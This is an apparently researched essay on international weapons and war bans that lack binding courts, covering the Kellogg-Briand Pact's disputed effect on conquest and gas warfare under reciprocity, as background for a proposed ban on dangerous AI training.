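# International Bans on Dangerous Technologies Without a Binding Court: Their Record, and What a Ban on Dangerous AI Training Would Need

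## Bans, courts and the other ways a treaty can be upheld

International bans on dangerous technologies are agreements in which states promise not to use, build or keep certain weapons. Governments have made such agreements on poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear weapons and landmines, and in 1928 they made one against war itself. The agreements bind the states that join them, but most have no court that could summon an accused state, rule against it and order a remedy. Lawyers and historians have long disagreed about whether the bans changed what states do without such a court. The question matters now because some researchers and campaigners propose an international ban on training dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and that ban would probably have no court either.

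A declaratory ban is a treaty or joint statement that forbids conduct but provides no inspection, penalty or court of its own. One example is the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), or Geneva Protocol, which is about a page long. Its parties accept a prohibition on poison gas in war, extend it to bacteriological methods, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counts 146 parties as of April 2025 and notes that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war and so did not limit acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. Another example is the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), better known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact. In Article I the parties renounce war as an instrument of national policy, and in Article II they agree to settle all disputes by peaceful means. The pact contained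 no sanctions, as Lehman and Phelps note in *Kellogg-Briand Pact*, and its makers relied on diplomacy and world opinion.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Enforcement is anything states or organisations do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Binding adjudication means that a court or tribunal decides a dispute, and the parties must accept its jurisdiction and obey its ruling. A treaty can have some of these without the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, has a large inspectorate and a procedure for penalties, but it does not let one party take another to court without its consent.

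### Why courts need consent

A national court can try a defendant who objects, because the state behind the court has power over everyone on its territory. No institution has that kind of power over states, so an international court normally has authority over a state only if the state has agreed to it.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, works on this principle. Its jurisdiction, governed by Article 36 of the *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice*, is not compulsory. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, a state must formally accept it, either generally and permanently or for one particular dispute. A state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction is bound by its decision in the case.

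A state can accept the Court's jurisdiction after a dispute has begun. In a text posted by the Council of Europe, the Court's President says that states relied on an agreement to submit an existing dispute in roughly 15% of contentious cases. A state can also file a case with no basis for jurisdiction and hope that its opponent accepts, either by an express declaration or by appearing and pleading. Lawyers call this form of acceptance *forum prorogatum*.

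Other states consent in advance, some by making a standing declaration under Article 36, paragraph 2. One edition of the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* counts 74 such declarations, well under half of the UN's 193 members. Declarations often carry exceptions, and states can change them. Poland withdrew its 1996 declaration in July 2024 and replaced it with one that contains a further reservation, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. In a handbook on accepting the Court's jurisdiction, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists its basis in consent among the reasons states prefer the ICJ for settling legal disputes.

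States can also consent in advance through a treaty clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. Many treaties have such a clause, and a state that ratifies one of these treaties without a reservation cannot later refuse the Court's jurisdiction over those disputes. International law therefore allows a weapons ban with binding adjudication, but the negotiators of the main bans left it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention mentions the ICJ, but Article XIV, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Settlement of Disputes*, allows referral only "by mutual consent". An accused state can keep the dispute out of court by withholding its agreement, unless it has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some other way.

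The UN Security Council is the other body that might act against a violator. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and its orders bind every UN member. Article 27 of the Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, requires nine of the Council's fifteen members to vote for any decision beyond procedure, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* lists the permanent members as China, France, Russia (in the seat of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can defeat such a measure by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

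Article 27 bars members from judging their own case only in limited circumstances. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and on settlement through regional bodies under paragraph 3 of Article 52. The duty to abstain does not apply to sanctions and military action, which fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto such measures against itself. It can also veto its own expulsion, because under the Charter of the United Nations the General Assembly can expel a member only on the Security Council's recommendation. The veto remained when the Council was reformed. An older United Nations commentary gives the original text of Article 27, which required seven votes instead of the current nine but had the same clause on permanent members. The United States and China, where most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, both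 hold a veto.

### What can uphold a ban instead

If no court can compel a state and the Security Council may be blocked, a ban can only work by other means.

Fear of retaliation in kind is the simplest way a ban can be upheld without a court. A government refrains from using a forbidden weapon because its enemy has the same weapon and would use it in return.

Reputation and stigma work through other people's opinion. Allies and voters may trust a state less if it breaks its word, and a weapon may become so shameful that even governments outside the treaty avoid it. The Geneva Protocol appealed to such opinion when it stated that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had condemned gas.

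Outcasting enforces a treaty by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, such as trade, recognition or membership. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies a form of this before any violation occurs. It bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or the special equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor the material.

Domestic law and military routine can uphold a treaty from inside the state. Parliaments make the forbidden act a crime, and armies drop the weapon from their manuals and training. After some years, a commander who wanted the weapon would have no stocks of it and no crews trained to use it.

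The last of the means is force. Other states bomb, blockade or invade to stop the violator, with or without the Security Council's approval.

These ways of upholding a treaty differ in how much evidence they need. Soldiers can recognise a gas attack without inspectors, and their own government can decide whether to retaliate. A trade embargo is harder to arrange because many governments must believe the accusation and accept losses of their own. A state cannot retaliate against, shame or embargo another over a secret laboratory it has not found, so verification matters even when no court is involved. Fear of retaliation can also restrain two enemies who have never signed a treaty, so a treaty may not be the reason that enemies hold back.

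### Compliance and effect

A country complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, but the rule has an effect only if the country would have acted differently without it. Suppose a small country with no chemical industry and no hostile neighbour joins a ban on chemical weapons. It complies fully, but the ban has no effect on its conduct because it never wanted such weapons.

A ban can also reduce the use of a weapon even when a state violates it. A state that had planned to use a weapon in twenty battles, but under a ban uses it in two, has broken the law twice, though the ban may still have had a large effect.

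Measuring a ban's effect means comparing what a state did with what it would have done without the ban, which nobody can observe. The comparison is harder still because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep, which researchers call the selection problem. In a hypothetical ban with 100 members, suppose 95 never wanted the weapon. Of the five that did, three cheat and two give it up. The compliance rate is 97%, but the ban has changed the conduct of at most two states, and perhaps none, since those two might have given up the weapon anyway to save money.

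Strict terms make a treaty's membership more selective. In 1997 the United States left the Oslo negotiations on a landmine ban after the other delegations rejected its proposals. The Arms Control Association reported that one dispute was over the continued stockpiling of mines in Korea. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said that the states in favour of the ban had not been willing to do whatever it took to secure American participation. The treaty kept its ban free of exceptions, but the United States, whose conduct it might have changed, did not join.

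Selection is weaker where joining a treaty requires little of a state. By Lehman and Phelps's count, 65 nations had pledged to observe the Kellogg-Briand Pact by 1933, and Germany, Italy and Japan were among the signatories. A signature on a declaratory ban is therefore poor evidence that a state intends to comply or that the ban affects what it does. There is better evidence when a state had the banned weapon, a motive to use it and an opportunity, but refrained. The evidence is stronger still if records from inside that government show officials giving the ban as a reason.

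### What the main treaties provide

The table lists the formal mechanisms for upholding six bans. "Referral" means a treaty procedure for bringing an alleged violation before a body that can act on it.

| Ban | Inspectors | Referral of violations | Compulsory court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (use of gas and germ weapons) | None | None | None |
| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 (war) | None | None | None |
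| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (spread of nuclear weapons) | International Atomic Energy Agency, but only in states without nuclear weapons | None in the treaty itself; the Agency's own Statute governs it | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Any party may complain to the UN Security Council | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Permanent inspectorate; any party may request a challenge inspection | The convention's Executive Council and Conference; in grave cases, the UN General Assembly and Security Council | None; ICJ by mutual consent |
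| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | No permanent inspectorate; the parties may send a fact-finding mission | Meeting of the parties | None |

The last column is the same for all six treaties. The other two columns vary a good deal, and age alone doesn't explain the differences. The biological convention has no inspectors, although the earlier nuclear treaty does. The Mine Ban Treaty, the newest of the six, has only 22 articles and, according to the Arms Control Association's comparison, lacks the extensive verification and compliance provisions of other arms treaties.

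Inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design. Article III, in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, requires only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that meet this definition are also the five with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

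The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed enforcement procedures, and governments judge violations under it. Any party can request a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site anywhere on another party's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The inspectors report the facts, and the Executive Council and the Conference of all parties vote on what follows from them. Under Article XII, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the Conference can suspend a violator's rights under the convention and recommend that members take collective measures. It must bring particularly grave cases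 to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where the veto applies again. The Conference cannot expel a party, because Article VIII protects every party's membership in the organisation. That limits outcasting, but it also keeps the violator obliged to admit inspectors.

A state that finds the rules intolerable can leave lawfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention each allow a party to withdraw, with three months' and 90 days' notice respectively, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain itself to the other parties and to the Security Council, but neither treaty gives a court the power to reject the explanation.

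### Training runs, chips and data centres

A ban on dangerous AI training would apply to a kind of computation. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, and one such operation is a FLOP. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) Developers train models on AI chips, processors that carry out many operations at once. A common reference point is the H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022 and that can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Since chips differ in speed, analysts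 count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Large runs need thousands of chips working together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their full speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals for a legal limit on training usually state it in total FLOP.

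## The 1928 ban on war and the problem of proving cause

For most of the twentieth century, the Kellogg-Briand Pact was widely seen as naive. Japan invaded Manchuria three years after signing it, and Germany invaded Poland eleven years after. The American diplomat George Kennan called the Pact "childish, just childish" (quoted in Glennon 2017, *How Not to End War*). In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued that the Pact ended the legal right of conquest, that states then largely gave up conquest, and that the world became far more peaceful as a result. Historians and political scientists have disputed almost every step of this argument.

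### What the Pact left out

The operative part of the Pact is two sentences long. The parties did not define aggression or appoint anyone to decide who had broken the Pact. The closest thing to a penalty is in the preamble, which says that a signatory that resorts to war should lose the benefits of the treaty.

Governments had recently rejected a stronger design. In 1924 the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, drafted the Geneva Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, which is separate from the 1925 gas protocol. As the historian Nicholas Mulder describes in Humanity's *Outlawry and its History*, it would have required members to submit all disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, and to impose economic sanctions on an aggressor. According to Mulder, the United States opposed the protocol because it claimed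 supremacy in the Americas under the Monroe Doctrine, and League members could have used the protocol to help Latin American states against it. Britain also objected, and the protocol never came into force. In 1928 both governments signed a ban on war that included no court or sanctions.

The text also has no exception for self-defence. Salmon Levinson, the Chicago lawyer who led the American campaign to outlaw war, thought the right of self-defence was too basic for any state to sign away and impossible to define. Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, told the Senate that the treaty would not interfere with that right or with enforcing the Monroe Doctrine. Each government could therefore decide whether its own war was defensive. According to Glennon, Japan relied on Kellogg's assurances in its later military actions in China.

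### Manchuria and Nuremberg

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the next year it set up a state there called Manchukuo. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, wrote to China and Japan in January 1932 that the United States did not intend to "recognize any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by means contrary to the Pact. The League soon adopted the same policy, now known as the Stimson Doctrine or non-recognition, under which other states refuse to treat a conquest as legally valid. Non-recognition is a mild form of outcasting. Hathaway and Shapiro note that a conqueror without recognition could not easily sell resources from the seized land, or even get mail delivered there. Japan accepted these consequences, left the League, and held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

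After the war, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union set up a tribunal at Nuremberg to try German leaders. Its charter listed "crimes against peace", which meant planning or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties. Defence lawyers objected that no law had made aggressive war a crime in 1939. The judges replied that Germany had renounced war in the Pact, so a war of aggression was illegal and those who planned and waged it were criminals. They added that the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, like the Pact, had provided no criminal court or sentences, yet military tribunals had long punished soldiers for breaking its rules. The tribunal convicted twelve defendants of crimes against peace.

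Germany never consented to this tribunal, which had power over the defendants because the Allies had won the war and occupied the country. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that the Pact was needed even as a legal basis for the trials. In Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), a set of reviews of *The Internationalists* with a reply by Hathaway and Shapiro, he argues that the victors would probably have held the trials anyway. He adds that Joseph Stalin, Hitler's accomplice in 1939, was not tried.

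### The argument and the data

In Hathaway and Shapiro's account, a state that claimed to have been wronged could lawfully go to war over it before 1928, and if it won, it became the legal owner of the land it took, however flimsy its claim. The Pact made war illegal, so a conqueror no longer gained title to the land. Other states could refuse to recognise the conquest, and they could favour the victim without giving the attacker lawful grounds for war against them. Since land was usually what made an expensive war worth fighting, states had less reason to start one, and conquest declined.

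To test the last step, they compiled more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014, building on the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database of conflicts. They counted a transfer as a conquest if it took place during a military conflict or through a lesser degree of force. The figures below come from their reply in the roundtable and their newspaper article, Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*. The exception is the conquest rate in the middle period, which comes from a review by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky, War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law*.

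| | 1816–1928 | 1929–1948 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquests a year | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| Land taken a year | 295,486 km² | Slightly less | 14,950 km² |
| An average state's risk of conquest in a year | 1.33% | Not given | 0.17% |

"Conquest" here usually means losing some territory rather than independence. An average state would lose land about once in 75 years at a risk of 1.33% a year, and about once in 590 years at 0.17%. The risk to each state fell by 87%, more than the 79% fall in the number of conquests, because there were many more states after 1948.

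Conquest went on at almost the old rate for the twenty years in the middle column, which looks bad for the Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that nearly all of those conquests were later reversed, including ones dating back to 1928, well before the Second World War began. The Allies returned Manchuria to China and freed Ethiopia, which Italy had conquered in 1936. The United States, Britain and France took almost no land. Hathaway and Shapiro call the Soviet Union, which did take land, the "striking exception".

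### Conquest before 1928

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes the view that the nineteenth century was lawless. He argues that the right of conquest gave a state authority over territory it had already conquered, but not a general permission to start wars for land. Many jurists in continental Europe and nearly all in South America denied even that authority. European empires seized vast territories from other peoples, but between 1815 and 1914 they took no colonial territory from one another. Goettlich attributes this restraint mainly to legal and moral rules that the empires applied among themselves but refused to extend to the people they ruled.

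This weakens the contrast between an age of force and an age of law, but it doesn't refute all of Hathaway and Shapiro's case. Goettlich agrees that the ban on conquest after 1945 was new in that it was absolute and covered all states. His history also shows that rules without a compulsory court can keep powerful states from taking each other's land when they all expect to gain from holding back.

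Other critics think the decisive change came between 1914 and 1928. Mueller argues that the First World War turned opinion in developed countries against war, and that the Pact codified a norm that already existed. Glennon and Mulder point to Article 10 of the League's 1919 Covenant, which already protected members' territory against aggression and whose language reappears in the UN Charter. Hathaway and Shapiro agree that the First World War changed attitudes, but say this change would not have altered the rules without a new law.

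### Whether losing legal title mattered

Stimson's note is their best evidence that the Pact changed policy. They ask why the United States would have refused to recognise a conquest in 1932 if governments had not signed the Pact. They call the Pact a "but-for" cause of the change in the short term, meaning the change would not have happened without it. This claim is too strong, because Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan had already told Japan in 1915 that the United States would not recognise agreements that impaired China's territorial integrity, and Stimson's note cited that ground as well as the Pact. The Pact allowed Stimson to turn an American position on China into a rule about war in general.

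In 1940 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht wrote a memorandum for Attorney General Robert Jackson, arguing that the Pact had ended the old duty of neutrals to treat both sides alike. Jackson used the argument in 1941 to defend Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied Britain and other enemies of Germany. An official citing the ban as a reason for a policy is rare and useful evidence, but it does not prove that the aid depended on the Pact. President Roosevelt's government already wanted Britain to survive and needed a legal defence for helping it.

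Evidence about the conquerors is thinner. A reviewer for Just Security searched the secret diary that Kido Koichi, a close aide to Emperor Hirohito, kept during the Manchurian crisis. In the entries from those months, Kido never mentioned the Pact or any rule against aggression. He worried about the unruly army, coup plots and punishment by the League, and he took some note of Stimson's statement. The reviewer offers this only as a quick check, but it suggests that at least one well-placed Japanese official cared about what other governments might do to Japan, not about the promise Japan had made.

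Non-recognition has also been patchy. Glennon objects that states may withhold recognition for any reason or none, so it does not prove that they think a conquest illegal. An analysis published by the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, found that most conquests since 1945 drew no international condemnation, and that other states accepted the conquests of Tibet and South Vietnam. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, cites his own earlier count of 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered non-recognition, and it lasted in ten of them. Northern Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974, is one place where non-recognition has lasted. Only Turkey recognises the state there, and it cannot trade directly with the European Union. Turkish troops have nevertheless remained for half a century.

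### The timing of the decline

Gunitsky's main objection is that the break in the data comes in 1948. If the Pact had stopped conquest, the rate of conquest should have dropped after 1928, but it barely changed. He and Glennon explain the reversals more simply, arguing that the Axis powers gave up their conquests because they lost the war.

Defeat explains why Germany, Italy and Japan gave the land up, but not why the United States, Britain and France kept so little of it, when victors in earlier wars had usually taken land. O'Mahoney cites a count of peace accords that ended wars in which one side had captured territory. Fewer than 5% of them restored the pre-war borders before 1919, and more than 90% did after 1970. Hathaway and Shapiro's case is strongest here, because the victors could have taken land and mostly refrained. But the Soviet Union had also joined the Pact, and it annexed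 territory at the end of the same war, so the Pact alone cannot account for the others' restraint.

Mulder instead dates the decline in conquest to well before the Pact. His article *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, in the journal Humanity, finds that only two territorial changes between March 1921 and April 1928 involved force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. Together they covered about 2,850 km². Two conquests in seven years is 0.29 a year, close to the rate of 0.26 that Hathaway and Shapiro report for the years after 1948. Their first period runs from 1816 to 1928, so it averages these quiet years with the more violent ones before them.

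The seven quiet years were a short period, and they ended with Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Still, the same data give reason to doubt the average for land taken. According to Mulder, empires conquered about 6 million km² in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. Those three decades account for roughly two-thirds of all the land conquered between 1816 and 1928. Much of the later fall in area therefore comes from the end of the colonial land rush, which had slowed long before Kellogg took office.

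### Rival causes

Several other changes that could have made conquest rarer happened at about the time it declined. The United States and then the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, American forces stayed in Europe and Asia, and governments founded the United Nations. Trade grew, democracies multiplied, and colonies became independent states. Gunitsky complains that Hathaway and Shapiro do not try to separate the effects of these changes from the Pact's statistically. Such a test would be hard to design because nearly every state joined the Pact, which leaves no comparison group of similar states outside it, and because any of these causes could explain a single worldwide drop in the 1940s.

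Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rival explanations depend on conquest having already lost its legal force. They argue that governments use nuclear weapons to deter attack, not to seize land, and that trade beats annexation only because annexations no longer "stick". Mulder thinks Hathaway and Shapiro have the relation between trade and conquest backwards. World trade boomed before 1914, when conquest was legal, and conquest returned in the 1930s after world trade collapsed.

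The historian Daniel Gorman suggested another cause, that states became better at governing their own territory and so had less to gain from taking their neighbours' land. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this cannot explain why governments responded to the seizure of Crimea with outrage and sanctions instead of puzzlement. That is a good argument that states now regard conquest as wrong, but it doesn't show why they so rarely attempt it.

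Mueller argued that if nobody had signed the Pact, the world would have turned out much the same. Hathaway and Shapiro answered that if two separate fires burn down a house, each is a cause of its destruction, even though either would have been enough. They also concede that if states had not outlawed war in 1928, they would very likely have restricted it in some other way later. The analogy supports calling the Pact a cause, but in using it they give up much of the claim that the Pact affected how states behaved. They are left with the claim that the rules changed sooner and more completely because of the Pact.

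### Small seizures and undeclared wars

The results depend heavily on what counts as conquest. Glennon says that Hathaway and Shapiro leave out wars in which the winner claimed no sovereignty over the land it occupied, wars that multinational organisations fought or approved, wars of independence, and threats that worked without fighting. Their count therefore omits the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defends a similar distinction. The United States toppled the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan but did not seek their territory, and the borders did not change.

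The historian Stephen Wertheim made a related complaint, noting that the Pact banned war but does not mention conquest. Its record on war in general is poor. Glennon cites 45 interstate wars that began in the seven decades after 1928, against 37 in the seven decades before. There were far more states in the later period, so the rate per state probably fell. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that the Pact did not end aggressive wars but maintain that it removed one of the main motives for such wars.

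The political scientist Dan Altman collected new data on attempted conquests, including the failed attempts that Ardeshir Pezeshk, then a doctoral candidate, had said were missing from older records. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945 but attempts to take parts of states remained common. The usual method is now the fait accompli, in which a government quickly seizes a small area and bets that the owner will not go to war over it. According to Altman's figures, as reported by O'Mahoney, unpopulated places made up 28% of targets before 1980 and 60% after, while places without a garrison rose from 31% to 60%.

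The results here also depend on how conflicts are coded. Mark Zacher had earlier found that land changed hands in 27% of territorial conflicts in 1951–2000, down from at least 67% in previous half-centuries. When Altman applied the same criteria to every period, the recent figure was 59%.

Altman concludes that states avoid actions likely to start a war but are not generally reluctant to move borders. On this view, conquest declined because war did, which reverses Hathaway and Shapiro's order of events. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, add that many seizures make little material sense and may stem from military officers' career incentives, in which case a rule about legal title would do little to prevent them.

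O'Mahoney reads the same evidence more favourably to the law. He argues that once war was no longer an accepted way to settle disputes, states changed how they fought wars and how they described them. Governments declared war in about 65% of nineteenth-century wars and in at most 9% of those after 1945. Peace treaties ended more than 70% of wars before 1950 and only 15% since. Mulder, in Humanity's *The Shifting Meaning of War and Peace*, calls some of these consequences counterproductive, because the ban gives governments a reason to fight wars without admitting to them. If both are right, the ban changed the behaviour even of states that broke it, partly by leading them to conceal their wars.

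### Crimea and Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, three years before *The Internationalists* appeared. Hathaway and Shapiro treated the annexation as an exception whose rarity supported their argument. They calculated that before 1928, states had conquered the equivalent of about 11 Crimeas every year. The Economist counted the annexation as the first large conquest since the late 1970s. Nearly all governments refused to recognise it, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions.

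Eight years of non-recognition and sanctions did not stop Russia from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Putin's government called the war a "special military operation". That September it annexed four more regions, citing referendums it had staged there rather than claiming a right of conquest. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. By 2025 Russia occupied roughly a fifth of Ukraine, about 115,000 km², which is more than seven times the average area conquered per year since 1948.

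Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts against any claim that the ban can restrain a nuclear power whose leader is willing to accept the losses of a conquest. It also complicates the argument that nuclear weapons ended conquest, since Russia's arsenal is one reason no outside army came to fight beside Ukraine's. But one war cannot show that the long decline in conquest is over. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes the newest dataset, from Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The main finding is still that large conquests have declined while small seizures persist.

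States that once upheld non-recognition have also begun to weaken it. In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, and Goettlich notes that an American president has since threatened to take over Canada and Greenland. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted to follow Russia if it keeps Ukrainian land, especially if the transfer gains international recognition. A peace settlement that recognised Russia's gains would give it the kind of legal title that Stimson refused Japan, which held Manchuria for about fourteen years without one.

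## Poison gas and the fear of retaliation

Lawyers and political scientists use "reciprocity" to mean restraint that depends on fear of retaliation in kind. Countries at war rely on it more than others do because they have already stopped trading with each other and have few other benefits to withhold. Morrow (2009) argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that the laws of war work only if the warring states enforce them on each other, because enemies have no higher authority to appeal to. He judges that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on attacking civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners have had mixed results.

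### How the threat works

A threat to retaliate in kind restrains an enemy only if the victim can detect a violation and tell who committed it. The victim must also have the same weapon or be able to get it soon, and its retaliation must hurt the violator enough to outweigh what the violator gained.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They give the gain or loss to two countries, A and B, in one month of a war, compared with a month in which neither uses gas. A's number comes first.

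| | B holds back | B uses gas |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A uses gas** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

In a war lasting a single month, each country does better by using gas, whatever the other does. Country A gets 2 instead of 0 if country B doesn't use gas, and −2 instead of −4 if B does. Both therefore use gas and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither used it.

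A longer war gives the victim time to retaliate. Suppose A starts using gas and B retaliates from the second month on. A gains 2 in the first month and loses 2 in every later month, so it breaks even after two months and is worse off from the third. If B needs five months to produce gas of its own, A gains 10 before B retaliates, and B must then use gas for five months to cancel that gain. If B can never retaliate, A gains 2 every month.

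When neither side knows how long the war will last, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its conduct alone. But both sides using gas every month is also an equilibrium, because a country that stopped by itself would see its payoff fall from −2 to −4. Morrow argues that a treaty helps by establishing which pattern both sides should expect. If so, a treaty can matter even when countries comply out of fear of retaliation.

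Morrow tested the idea on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. According to a review by Chilton, Morrow paired the enemies in each war and scored how well each country complied in nine areas of the law. Pairs in which both countries had ratified the relevant treaty were more likely to show restraint. Selection could explain part of that result, if countries already inclined to comply were more likely to ratify. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* also found that average compliance varied with how much opportunity individuals had to commit violations. That helps explain the good record on gas, because a soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own but a gas attack needs stocks, specialists and orders from above.

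### The Hague declaration and Ypres

Governments banned gas shells before anyone had developed one. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the war on either side. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter much. Britain joined only in 1907 (FCDO 1907), and the United States stayed out.

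The wording left large gaps. It did not cover a shell that scattered both gas and metal splinters, because the shell had more than one purpose, or a gas cylinder, because a cylinder is not a projectile.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. NDU Press (2020) notes that hardly anyone disputed that the gases of the First World War were poison, and the major powers had also ratified a general Hague ban on poison. Lawyers had more room to argue over whether the 1899 declaration covered gas released from cylinders. Germany also claimed that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

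Some German commanders had foreseen retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would use gas too, and that the wind in that region blew more often towards the German lines than away from them. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and by the end of the war all the main armies on the Western Front were firing gas shells. The prospect of retaliation did not deter Germany from attacking at Ypres, because Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and its enemies had no comparable weapon ready. Retaliation did not stop gas warfare afterwards either, because neither side could gain by stopping alone.

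### A promise not to strike first

The negotiators of the 1925 Geneva Protocol understood that retaliation required both sides to have gas. The United States initially proposed a ban on gas exports at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. In Zanders's account, delegates objected that such a ban would leave countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that stopping the trade made sense only if all states also gave up chemical warfare. The conference dropped the export ban, so countries that could not make gas could still buy it. It prohibited the use of gas instead, and extended the prohibition to bacteriological weapons at Poland's request.

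The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract that stops applying once one party breaks it. Colonies and insurgents were not parties, so the Protocol did not protect them. Many governments stated their right to retaliate in reservations, the conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), France's 1926 reservation bound it only towards other parties, and freed it from its obligations towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the Protocol. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* (1925) lists the same two conditions for the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930. The United States did not become a party until 1975, and its reservation allowed retaliation only with chemical weapons.

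These conditions turned the Protocol into an agreement not to use gas first. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) finds both kinds of condition throughout the law of war, which grew out of rules that applied only between states with matching commitments and that a state could suspend when its enemy broke them. Later treaties moved away from such conditions. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban the weapons under all circumstances, and most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also reject conditional restraint, though the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that states and soldiers still expect restraint from the other side and judge fairness by it.

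### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries had joined the Protocol, but Italian aircraft bombed and sprayed soldiers and villagers with mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. The Ethiopians had few masks and no gas of their own. Price and Tannenwald report that Italy's government defended its use of gas by saying Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. It did not claim that gas was humane, as Germany had in 1915. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League in June 1936, after Italy had taken his capital. The League lifted its sanctions on Italy the next month.

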